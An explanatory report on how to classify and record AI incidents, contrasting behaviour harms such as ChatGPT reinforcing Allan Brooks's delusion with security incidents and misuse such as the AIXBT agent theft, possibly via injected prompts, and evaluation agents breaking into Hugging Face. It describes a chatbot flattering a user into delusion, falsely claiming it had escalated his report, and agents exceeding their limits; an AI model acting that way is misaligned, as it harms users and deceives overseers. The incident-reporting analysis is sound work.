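# Separating AI behaviour harms from security incidents in incident reporting

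## What is an AI incident, and what counts as behaviour harm, breach or misuse?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Some definitions also include near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Companies, users and victims report incidents to public databases, regulators and the security teams of software vendors. Recipients use the reports to prevent similar incidents, spot new risks and, as Wei and Heim (2025) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, estimate risks for insurance. How the reporter classifies an incident matters because different kinds need different responses. A developer can retrain a model that flatters its users into harm, but retraining does nothing about a stolen password or a fraudster using a tool that works as intended.

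Four cases show how varied these events are:

- A chatbot agreed with a user's false beliefs and so reinforced a delusion.
- In March 2025 an attacker got two fraudulent prompts to AIXBT, an AI agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets and holds a wallet of its own. The agent transferred 55.5 ETH (ether, the currency of the Ethereum network), worth about $106,200.
- A man in Nanjing, China, used face-swapping software to pass a payment platform's facial recognition and get into 23 people's accounts.
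- In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Behaviour harm, security incident, misuse, hybrid event

Behaviour harm is harm from what a model says or does with no attacker involved. In the delusion case, for example, nobody broke into the chatbot or set out to hurt the user. The category is wide. *When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security*, a post on the policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), includes two very different examples. A traffic camera misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, which led British officials to fine a stranger, and an Alexa assistant recommended a dangerous TikTok challenge to a ten-year-old.

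A security incident compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data or the system without permission, and availability means that authorised users can reach both when they need them. Stealing a customer list damages confidentiality, tampering with account balances damages integrity, and flooding a server until it stops responding damages availability. A breach is a narrower category. IANS Research's *Tailor Your Definition of 'Incident' to Your Organization* (2023) quotes definitions from the telecoms company Verizon, under which a security incident becomes a breach only after somebody has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. Neither of Verizon's definitions mentions an attacker, and this omission matters a good deal once AI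 agents start breaking into systems.

The AIXBT case looks like a security incident, but it is unclear whether the model's behaviour also contributed. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, the attacker reportedly entered the agent's dashboard at 2 a.m. UTC on 18 March 2025 and queued the two prompts. The attacker had no right to give the agent instructions, so integrity failed. The agent's maintainer, 0rxbt, described a "dashboard access hack" that was "not a result of agent manipulation", as The Block reported in *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), and responded by pausing the dashboard, swapping servers and moving the keys. The Block's reporter thought it more likely that the attacker had coaxed the agent with a series of social media posts, possibly with injected commands, and noted that nobody had yet published a detailed technical account. In 0rxbt's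 account, the language model hardly mattered, because an intruder with dashboard access could just as well have used a "send" button. If the reporter was right, the weakness was the model's inability to tell a stranger's instructions from its owner's, which moving the keys would not fix.

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of a working AI system to harm others. One example is a fraud in Nanjing, described in a Chinese television report archived as the AI Incident Database's *Report 5601* (2025). A man, named in reports only as Fu, bought more than 1.95 million pieces of personal information online. Face-swapping software let him produce videos of a person turning their head and opening their mouth, as some platforms require at login. He tried several payment platforms and got into 23 accounts on one of them. He changed the payment password and linked phone number on five accounts, and used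 one victim's bank card to buy two phones for 15,996 yuan. In October 2024 a court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison for credit card fraud and infringing citizens' personal information.

The face-swapping software did not malfunction, but the platform had a security flaw. The prosecutor Xu Jia explained that a face scan alone was enough to get in and change a password, and that one more identity check would have stopped Fu. The prosecutors sent the platform a formal warning, and it has since fixed the problem. The same event was therefore both misuse of the face-swapping software and a security incident at the platform. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) treats misuse, failure and security as overlapping ways of looking at an event, so editors need not pick one.

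McGregor, who heads the Responsible AI Collaborative, the organisation behind the database, draws the line between misuse and security differently. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a US government workshop, McGregor (2026) argued that misuse becomes a security matter wherever guardrails exist. If a user gets a company's hosted model to serve a request it is not supposed to serve, that is a security incident. On this view, a scammer who makes a fake video with an unrestricted tool commits only misuse. Making the same video by getting around a hosted model's safeguards is also a security incident, even though the victim would not notice any difference.

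A hybrid event belongs to more than one category, and the Hugging Face break-in is the hardest example. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) mentions recent cases at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents went beyond their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Unauthorised access is a security incident by any of the usual definitions, but the cause here was a model's behaviour, with no human attacker directing it. Security teams are starting to see milder versions. Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told a 2026 conference that companies' own agents now commonly cause unintended events that security staff have to manage, according to TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*.

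### Events and standing weaknesses

Each of the four cases is an event that happened to someone at a particular time. A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit to compromise security, and it can exist for years without anyone exploiting it. Known software vulnerabilities get an identifier on a public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The term "flaw" is broader and covers any model behaviour outside the stated intent and scope of the model's design, whether or not anyone can exploit it. A chatbot's tendency to go along with delusions may be a flaw, and one particular user's breakdown is an incident. The face-only login in Nanjing was a vulnerability before Fu found it. The platform's repair removed the vulnerability but did not undo Fu's entry into 23 people's accounts.

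The AI Incident Database had to decide early whether a weakness counts as an incident, because people kept submitting reports of them. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, give the example of a news story about small changes to street signs that fool machine-learning systems. They did not count it as an incident because nobody had yet exploited the weakness on a road, and they created a separate class of "issues" for such reports. Under the current guide by Atherton and McGregor, a vulnerability report generally stays an issue until attackers use the weakness, a real target comes credibly close to harm, or a system's unsafe permissions lead to actual unauthorised access. A laboratory proof of concept normally does not qualify as an incident.

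### Three definitions of an AI incident

McGregor recalled in a talk that he and others settled on the word "incident" when they began collecting AI cases in a spreadsheet in 2018. "Accident" left out intentional harm, "vulnerability" and "hazard" did not name an event, and "misuse" and "crash" were too specific. The collection was modelled on aviation's shared records, but aviation uses "incident" more narrowly. In an example from the AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"*, a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but if it burns crew members it is an accident. People who collect AI cases mostly call both incidents, and they disagree about how broadly to include near misses.

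The AI Incident Database holds more than 1,200 incidents, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its editors accept an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. They do not judge whether every allegation is true. To decide whether the system played a part, they use a but-for test, which asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The AIXBT case is harder to decide on that test than it looks, if 0rxbt was right about the dashboard. A near harm counts only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, which is a near harm, whereas a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts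 down usually is not.

The OECD's definition requires actual harm. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard". The robot that the worker stopped in time would therefore be an incident in one collection and a hazard in the other.

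AIAAIC, a public repository of AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies, also counts potential harm. Its definition, which Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) quote in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, covers an event that "causes or potentially causes harm". The event must also be sudden, become public and take the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. A delusion that grows over many conversations is hard to call sudden, so it fits more easily under the OECD's definition, which includes a "series of events".

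| Source of the definition | Must harm have happened? | Where a near miss goes | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | No | Incident, if something outside the system prevented the harm | The AI system must have played an important part |
| OECD | Yes | Hazard | The harm must be of a listed type |
| AIAAIC | No | Incident | The event must be sudden and public |

All four cases did some damage, so these differences show up more in the harm that nearly happened around them. Fu also tried other payment platforms and failed, and the prosecutor thought this was because their risk controls were stricter. Under the OECD's definitions, those attempts could at most be hazards. An AI Incident Database editor who was considering the face-swapping software might record a near harm, because the platforms' controls were independent of that software, while one who was considering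 the platforms might record nothing, because their safeguards worked as designed.

Wei and Heim found no consensus on the definition of an AI incident as of July 2025; their own working definition includes near misses. A year later, Sidhu and colleagues still found the definitions inconsistent. They observe that most definitions written for policy are based on harm that has already occurred. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" this way, while California's SB 53 also covers some events that come before any harm.

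### Safety and security

People in the field usually separate safety from security by who needs protecting from whom. Pustozerova and colleagues say that safety protects outsiders from the AI system, while security protects the AI system from malicious outsiders. The OECD post treats security as the part of safety that deals with adversaries, and adds that every security incident is a harm event but not the reverse. It gives the example of lettuce, which can kill someone without anyone having attacked the food supply. The distinction matters in practice because a report about an attack needs facts about the attacker, which would be irrelevant in a report about an AI system misreading a shirt.

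Under this rule, the delusion case is fairly clearly a safety incident and AIXBT a security incident. The face-swap fraud is harder to classify because it involves two AI systems. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1163* lists both the payment platform and the face-swapping technology as implicated. Fu attacked the facial recognition, which makes it a security incident, but his victims needed protection from what he could do with the face-swapping software, which sounds more like safety. Institutions differ on it too. The OECD post classes the fraud as an AI security incident because an attacker intended it. *AI Incident Management*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes plans for one stream of work on attacks against AI and another on both misuse and malfunction. A fraudster's use of a face-swapping tool would seem to belong in the second.

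The rule works worst for the Hugging Face break-in, where the AI system was the intruder. Because outsiders needed protection from the system, the rule classifies the event as a safety incident. But those outsiders suffered a break-in, and a security team would want to know how the agents got in, what they reached and whether the hole is still open. The OECD post's distinction between accidental incidents and intentional ones "caused by an attacker" doesn't help either, because the agents attacked but no person meant them to. Pustozerova and colleagues, who study attacks on agents, leave such cases outside their main scope and suggest only that their way of describing an agent could be useful there too.

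### Cause, intent and harm

A person filing a report has to say what caused the event, whether anyone intended it, and what harm followed. The category names tend to combine these three separate questions.

| Case | Cause | Intent | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusion | The chatbot's replies | Nobody meant harm | Damage to the user's mental health |
| AIXBT | An intruder's prompts, which the agent carried out | The attacker meant to steal | Loss of 55.5 ETH |
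| Face-swap fraud | A working tool and a login that relied on the face alone | Fu meant to steal | Intrusion into 23 accounts, theft of 15,996 yuan |
| Hugging Face break-in | The agents' own actions | No person meant it | Unauthorised access to another company's systems |

"Behaviour harm" mainly describes a cause, "misuse" describes an intent, and "security incident", in Verizon's sense, describes an effect on a system or its data, so one event can fit several of these terms. For example, the OECD monitor's entry *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) includes an explanation, written by a language model, that within two sentences describes the theft as "a malfunction or misuse" and also as a security breach. Each term is defensible, but together they give almost no help to a reader who wants to know what to fix.

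Classification schemes can separate the questions by giving each its own field, or facet. Sidhu and colleagues note that some existing schemes classify why an incident occurred and others what harm it did, and see no conflict in using several at once. An early scheme in the AI Incident Database had one field for the probable level of intent and another for whether harm occurred or nearly occurred. Annotators marked 72 incidents as accidents. They found harm in 41 incidents and near misses in 15, and could not tell for another 44.

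## Why are manipulation and delusion reinforcement hard to record as incidents?

An incident record usually gives a date, a system, a harm and some account of how the system contributed. A theft from a crypto wallet leaves evidence of most of these, because the transfer has a time and an amount. When a chatbot manipulates a user or reinforces a delusion, the harm builds up over days or months in a private conversation. Most of the replies look harmless on their own, and the user may think the conversation is going well.

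### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT, May 2025

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, is the delusion case among the four. His case is unusually well documented because he let others read the transcripts. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied all of them, more than a million words from about 300 hours of conversation. Many of the details below come from Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025). Brooks's lawyers wrote it to win a case, but it reproduces several of ChatGPT's messages with their time stamps.

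Brooks had used ChatGPT since 2023 for e-mails and recipes. In May 2025 he asked it to explain pi in simple terms, and the conversation moved on to number theory and physics. When he remarked that current methods seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world", ChatGPT called the remark incredibly insightful. It later named his supposed new framework "chronoarithmics". Brooks recalled in Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) that when he pointed out he had not graduated from high school, ChatGPT answered that this gave him a unique perspective.

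ChatGPT then wrote that the new mathematics could break the encryption that protects payments and private messages. When Brooks asked whether it was stuck in some kind of role play, it replied, at 2:56 a.m. on 13 May, that he was not hallucinating and had already "cracked 1024-bit keys". On 19 May he wrote that his brother thought he was experiencing some sort of mania. ChatGPT replied that he was neither manic nor delusional, and that his brother had not been there for the whole process. Brooks e-mailed the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and others, and ChatGPT helped draft the e-mails. His lawyers say that he asked for a reality check more than 50 times and that the 300 hours fell within 21 days, which is about 14 hours a day.

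The delusion ended when Brooks described his discoveries to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were real at close to 0%. He then confronted ChatGPT. After a long exchange, it conceded in a message of 24 May that none of it had been real.

Brooks then tried to report what had happened, at first through ChatGPT itself. It falsely replied that it had escalated the conversation and that OpenAI's staff would review it as "a high-severity incident". OpenAI later confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no means of sending such a report. Brooks also e-mailed OpenAI's support staff. Adler found their answers largely generic, with advice on personalisation settings, although according to the complaint one agent eventually wrote that the case showed "a critical failure in the safeguards". Brooks had recognised the harm and held the evidence, but he still struggled to get a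 report to anyone who could act on it.

Adler also tested ChatGPT's messages with classifiers, programs that check text for a particular quality. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that OpenAI developed them in research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and released them publicly. In one conversation with more than 200 messages from ChatGPT, the classifiers flagged 83% of its messages for over-validating Brooks, 86% for unwavering agreement and 91% for affirming that he was unique. Adler noted that the rates vary between conversations, so these figures do not describe the whole million words.

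### How ordinary replies add up to a delusion

The process starts in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring kinds of response become more likely. One of these signals can be users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concedes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that such feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses. A model trained on it can therefore become sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy.

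Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found in *Who's in Charge?* that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. A company that trained on those ratings without correction would reward the behaviour it wants to prevent.

The next step needs a long conversation, because a chatbot writes each reply from the text so far, including its own earlier replies. On 13 May ChatGPT cited the cracked keys as proof that the conversation was not a fantasy, although ChatGPT itself had vouched for the tests. In the message about Brooks's brother, it listed Brooks's requests for peer review and verification among the reasons he could not be deluded. ChatGPT's memory feature can also carry details from one conversation into the next. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has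 no evidence that it does so broadly.

Most of the individual replies are hard to fault. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They drew up 28 codes for kinds of message and had a language model apply them, then checked a sample by hand. The sample showed 78% accuracy. Sycophancy of some kind appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, but the most common kinds were quite mild:

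- 37.5% of chatbot messages ascribed grand significance to the user or the ideas.
- 36.3% summarised what the user had just written, which is also what a good listener does.

In these logs, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, and in about a tenth of those cases the chatbot went on to encourage or facilitate it. A reviewer could date such a plain failure and file it as an incident, but would probably find only some flattery in a random message from Brooks's transcript.

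The chat logs are also too long for a reviewer to read in full, averaging about 20,000 messages per person. Half of the 4,761 conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the mean was about 82, so a minority of very long conversations contain much of the text. Conversations tended to continue for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Moore and colleagues could not tell whether such messages keep people talking or whether long conversations lead to them.

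### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Shortly before Brooks's crisis, an OpenAI update exposed ChatGPT's users to the same kind of fault all at once. The company released the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. At the time 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

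OpenAI says it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including an extra reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It had no release test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, so the company was better prepared for misuse than for behaviour harm. It has since promised to let behaviour problems block a release as well.

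Willison (2025), a software blogger, compared OpenAI's account to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails, except that the incident was a "personality bug". The event is easy to record in that form because the account includes a product version, exact dates, a probable cause and a fix. But the account does not identify anyone the update harmed. The record of Brooks's case identifies the victim but does not trace the fault to any one change.

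Brooks's lawyers connect the two events and complain that the withdrawal did not protect him. The dates partly support them. OpenAI had finished restoring the older version by the end of April, so Brooks was apparently using the version the company called more balanced. An incident record marked "fixed" on 29 April would have been accurate about the update, but it would have wrongly implied that the tendency behind it was fixed too.

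That tendency has persisted through several generations of models. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version and that the company had improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. But *DelusionEval* (2026), by a team that again included Moore, found that current chatbots still behave in ways typical of delusional spirals. The researchers took transcripts from 18 affected users, cut them off at 677 points and had newer models continue. This tests how models behave once a delusional conversation is under way, not how often ordinary users get into one.

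### How often does it happen?

The best-known figures are OpenAI's own, from *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The company estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

These percentages look tiny until one multiplies them by the number of users. OpenAI gave its weekly users as 800 million, so the sum for psychosis or mania is:

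0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000 people a week

Michigan Public published the same calculation but warned that reporters could not verify the percentage. The calculation gives 1.2 million people for signs of suicidal planning. The two numbers can't be added because some people show both kinds of signs.

The signs are rare, which makes them hard to count. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 700 people in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier catches 99% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 693 people correctly and 9,993 wrongly. OpenAI gives no error rates for its own detection in its post, and it warns that the estimates may change materially as the methods improve.

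A bigger difficulty for incident reporting is that the 560,000 are people with possible symptoms, and ChatGPT may have harmed none, some or many of them. The count would include someone in a manic episode who got a sensible reply and called a doctor. OpenAI reported that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental-health conversations by 65%, but it gave no starting rate for real use, so outsiders cannot work out how many remained.

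Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring what the chatbot did. They had Claude models rate 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. The models rated 0.076% of these as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusional belief or made up information. The researchers also found signs that the user had taken on a distorted belief, such as acting on it, in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720. They say their estimates of such effects are probably a lower bound, since people who act on bad advice often don't come back to tell the chatbot.

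| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weekly ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Weekly ChatGPT users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude conversations with signs that a distortion had taken hold | 0.048% |

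The 0.07% and the 0.076% agree only by coincidence. The first is a share of people and describes their state of mind, while the second is a share of conversations and describes mostly the model's replies. Both also come from companies studying their own products. Sharma and colleagues did check their ratings against human ones, and more than 95% fell within one level of the human rating, though that is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

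Studies of people who came forward cannot show how common these harms are. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group that Brooks helped to found. Clinicians found descriptions of delusions in 102 of them, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Four reports described a death by suicide. The reports were unverified and came from people who wanted to report harm, so Morrin and colleagues present them as an early warning and make no claim about prevalence or cause. Many of Moore's participants also came through support groups, including the Human Line Project, so the two studies may partly describe the same people.

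### Dates, causes and witnesses

Brooks's incident has no clear start or end. The question about pi and its answer were harmless. A record could start with the first flattering reply, the claim about encryption or his first e-mail to the authorities, and it could end with Gemini's reply or continue through the therapy he later needed. Sidhu and colleagues list the start and end of an incident among the field's open problems. Only 86 of the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed gave the month in which the harm began. Among the reports that gave the duration of symptoms, the median was four months.

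Causation is even harder to establish, because people also develop delusions without using a chatbot. A but-for test requires judging whether this person would have done so anyway. In the case report *You're Not Crazy*, doctors treated a woman for a psychosis that they associated with ChatGPT use. They discharged her with a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis, with bipolar disorder still to be ruled out. She went back to ChatGPT, and her psychiatrist stopped her antipsychotic drug and restarted an antidepressant and a stimulant. About three months later, after losing sleep while flying, she fell ill again. By then ChatGPT ran on a newer model that she found "much harder to manipulate". The chatbot, the drugs, the lost sleep and an underlying illness could each have contributed, so anyone filling in a form with one box for the cause would have to guess.

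Brooks had no history of mental illness, which makes it easier to attribute his delusion to the chatbot. But someone who spends 14 hours a day with a chatbot is probably also sleeping badly, and lost sleep can be both a result of the conversation and a cause of the delusion. His suit claims defective design and failure to warn. In February 2026 it became part of a coordinated proceeding in California's state courts, according to Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. A public database that accepts alleged harms can list the case before a verdict, but a regulator that wants to require a fix will need more than an allegation.

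Unlike most victims of theft, a deluded person, almost by definition, doesn't know that anything is wrong. A man from upstate New York, whom Michigan Public calls James, spent $900 on a computer to free ChatGPT from OpenAI because he believed it was alive. He realised what had happened to him only when he read a newspaper article about Brooks. In the reports they studied, Morrin and colleagues found that 60% of the accounts by relatives, partners and others described a loss of insight, compared with 22% of users' own accounts. They suggest that people in an acute episode may be unable to recognise or report it, though relatives may also report mainly the worst cases.

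Relatives can see that someone has stopped sleeping or lost a job, but they usually haven't read the conversation. About 21% of users reported that the chatbot had encouraged harm, compared with 1% of other reporters. Part of that gap exists because the form for relatives and friends had no question about what the chatbot had written. A good record of such a case may need two reporters, one who saw the illness and one who has the transcript.

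The transcript is rightly private, because it can contain details of somebody's illness, sex life and family quarrels. Moore and colleagues advertised for months and obtained 19 usable sets of logs. Sharma and colleagues had access to far more, but worked with automated summaries to protect users, so they could not find out what happened to anyone afterwards. The company that runs the chatbot could look for warning signs in its own logs. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers able to detect the over-validation in Brooks's case, but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". If people run a downloaded model on their own computers, its developer sees no incidents at all, as Matias and Zhang point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026).

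### Will automated monitors catch it?

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Yan et al., 2025) found that people such as engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the incidents, and automated monitors reported the rest. For other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%. The generative AI services were young, with 45.9% still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. The monitors also had a higher false alarm rate than people, at 11.0% compared with 6.6%.

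Sidhu and colleagues cite the 38.3% as a sign of gaps in automated detection, and add that providers may be unable to detect harm spread thinly over many people. The figure should not be applied to behaviour harm, because Yan and colleagues counted faults in running a service, which customers notice when it stops working or returns invalid output. ChatGPT kept working throughout Brooks's delusion, and he bought a subscription partway through. Yan and colleagues' percentage also covers only incidents that a person or a monitor reported. If most victims of a delusion never report it and monitors aren't looking for it, people could report nearly all the known cases while most cases stay unknown.

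Here too, monitors seem to detect only what engineers built them to detect. OpenAI's tests before the April update measured many things, but not sycophancy. The warning came from testers who had a vague feeling that something was off, and the company overruled them.

### One incident or thousands?

The April update could count as one incident, because it was one faulty release with one fix, or as one incident for each person it harmed, a number nobody knows. Sidhu and colleagues leave open how to count repeated failures of the same kind and harm that one model spreads over many people.

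Counting one incident per fault suits the developer, who has one thing to repair, but it gives a release that unsettled a few hundred people the same count as one that hurt a hundred thousand. Counting every case produces an unmanageable number of incidents. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, if the rate they found held, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Each day's total would be roughly 60 times the number of incidents in the entire AI Incident Database, and most of those conversations would have little consequence.

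For this kind of harm, a rate is often more informative than case reports. The reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed show a cluster of cases beginning between April and September 2025. ChatGPT may have become more dangerous after that spring's changes, or more people may simply have been using it. Case reports can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows how many users they come from. A weekly rate of replies that affirm delusional beliefs, broken down by model version, could settle the question and would have a fair chance of showing a jump on the weekend of a faulty release.

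Rates can also mislead. In the Claude data, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for distortion of some kind, against under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. The overall rate could therefore fall just because more programmers signed up. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones, in which case they couldn't be used to tell whether rates are rising or falling. So far, the companies choose what to measure and when to publish. Moore and colleagues want them to share anonymised data on harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers and health authorities, which would at least let people outside the companies count cases.

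Adler read one man's transcript to the end and found that ChatGPT claims to have sent OpenAI reports that it never sent. No rate would have revealed this. Developers and regulators need rates to know whether a fault is spreading, but they still need individual cases to understand how a person came to be hurt.

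## What does a security report need that a behaviour report does not?

Allan Brooks's transcript shows fairly well how ChatGPT drew him into a delusion, and a developer could start work on a fix with little else. A transcript of the AIXBT theft would show two prompts and a transfer, but not how the intruder reached the dashboard, whether someone else could still do the same, or whether other agents have the same vulnerability. A security team needs those facts to decide what to repair and whom to tell.

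Sean McGregor and Kathrin Grosse, a security researcher, made this argument in August 2025 in the OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents*. The standards bodies ETSI and ISO were considering building on the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents. McGregor and Grosse warned that security professionals might not adopt the framework because it lacks the information they work with. It has 29 fields, such as who suffered harm and what the effects were. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap* that none of the fields concerns an attacker or what an attacker can do.

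### What defenders have to find out

McGregor and Grosse illustrate the difference with facial recognition. Suppose a system regularly fails to recognise people with certain features as human. It harms those people without any attacker, and a useful report covers who they are and how the system treats them. Now suppose that people alter their own features so that the same software, in a home security camera, no longer sees them. The danger then depends on four further facts:

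- how easily people can alter their features in this way
- how many people know that it works
- how common the camera is
- whether other products contain the same components.

The OECD framework covers none of these. They matter because an attack can go from one case to thousands as soon as others learn the method, and a single report may be the only warning. Malfunctions are more predictable because they occur about as often as the conditions that cause them, so past cases are a reasonable guide to future ones.

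Requiring everyone who files a report to answer security questions would also cause harm. McGregor and Grosse describe security professionals who want detailed attack documentation for incidents involving robots or human rights, where it crowds out the facts that matter. Brooks already struggled to get a report to anyone at OpenAI, and a form that required him to name the attacker's method would have given him another reason to give up.

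### Publish now or keep quiet?

The same facts determine when to publish. If a weakness is already well known to attackers, secrecy protects nobody and defenders may as well publish it. McGregor and Grosse explain that if very few people know about it, the case for secrecy is stronger until the owners of affected systems can install a fix. Making that judgement requires knowing how many attackers could use the weakness.

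For ordinary software, researchers can measure the quiet period. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) defines the "disclosure gap" as the number of days between the reservation of a CVE identifier and its publication. A vendor reserves the identifier once it has accepted a report or confirmed a flaw, so during the gap the vendor knows about a flaw that has not been made public. Whoever found the flaw knew about it earlier, so the gap is a minimum estimate of the quiet period.

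A quiet period would not have helped Brooks. A criminal gains very little from knowing that a chatbot flatters people, but a user or a worried brother can act on that knowledge at once. James, the man who bought a computer to free ChatGPT, came to his senses because he read newspaper coverage of Brooks. According to Futurism, Brooks tried to file his report so that OpenAI could fix ChatGPT's behaviour for other users.

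Some cases call for both secrecy and a warning. Before the payment platform in Nanjing repaired its login, announcing that a face scan alone would open an account could have attracted more fraudsters, but saying nothing left account holders exposed. One option is to publish the danger but withhold the method. The platform could have told customers to watch for changed passwords and linked phone numbers without explaining how Fu produced his videos. But attackers can learn where to look from even a vague warning, so warnings are most useful when users can do something to protect themselves.

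The case for secrecy also depends on a fix coming. Many weaknesses in AI models have no reliable fix, as Bieringer and colleagues note, so waiting for one before disclosing the weakness could take years. They propose "disclosure datasets", in which organisations would collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, giving providers time to restrict access or add other defences before each batch appeared. Batches suit attacks that only a developer can defend against, but they would be far too slow for something like the April 2025 update to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released and withdrew within a week.

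A private report also needs someone to receive it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% explicitly mentioned AI security in their disclosure documents. A researcher who finds a weakness in a product whose vendor has no reporting channel may have to either publish it or leave the vendor uninformed. It is still unclear whether coordinated disclosure needs new rules for flaws in models.

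### Fields for attacks on AI systems

Bieringer and colleagues propose a detailed form for incidents in which somebody attacked an AI system. It includes the following:

- the type of attack, and whether it targeted the model alone
- who had access to the model, its inputs and its training and test data
- which security measures were in place, and whether and how the attacker got around them
- any fail-safe, such as a person taking over
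- the effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability
- the resulting harm, and any law or standard that the incident violated
- whether other AI systems might be affected.

The questions about access help to answer the last one. An attack that depends on changing a system's inputs is a threat only if outsiders can reach those inputs. The system's purpose matters too, because the same attack on the same model can do serious harm in one product and little in another. Bieringer and colleagues point out that confusing red with green is far more serious in a self-driving car than at a supermarket checkout, where the system may only be sorting apples.

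Much of the form is needed because AI systems fail differently from other software. A CVE entry usually describes one bug in one program, and anyone who runs the program can look it up and install the fix. The known weaknesses of AI models, by contrast, affect almost all models of a given kind. Another report that somebody can fool an image classifier therefore adds little, so Bieringer and colleagues want reports to show which weaknesses attackers really use. Developers can't test every possible input, so they could use these reports to decide what to test first.

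The form also separates attacks that do the same damage. A thief can copy a model's file from a server, or query the model enough times to train an imitation on its answers. Bieringer and colleagues report that practitioners tend not to distinguish the two and look only at the result, a leaked model. But better server security stops only the copying. Likewise, the two accounts of the AIXBT theft describe the same loss but require different fixes.

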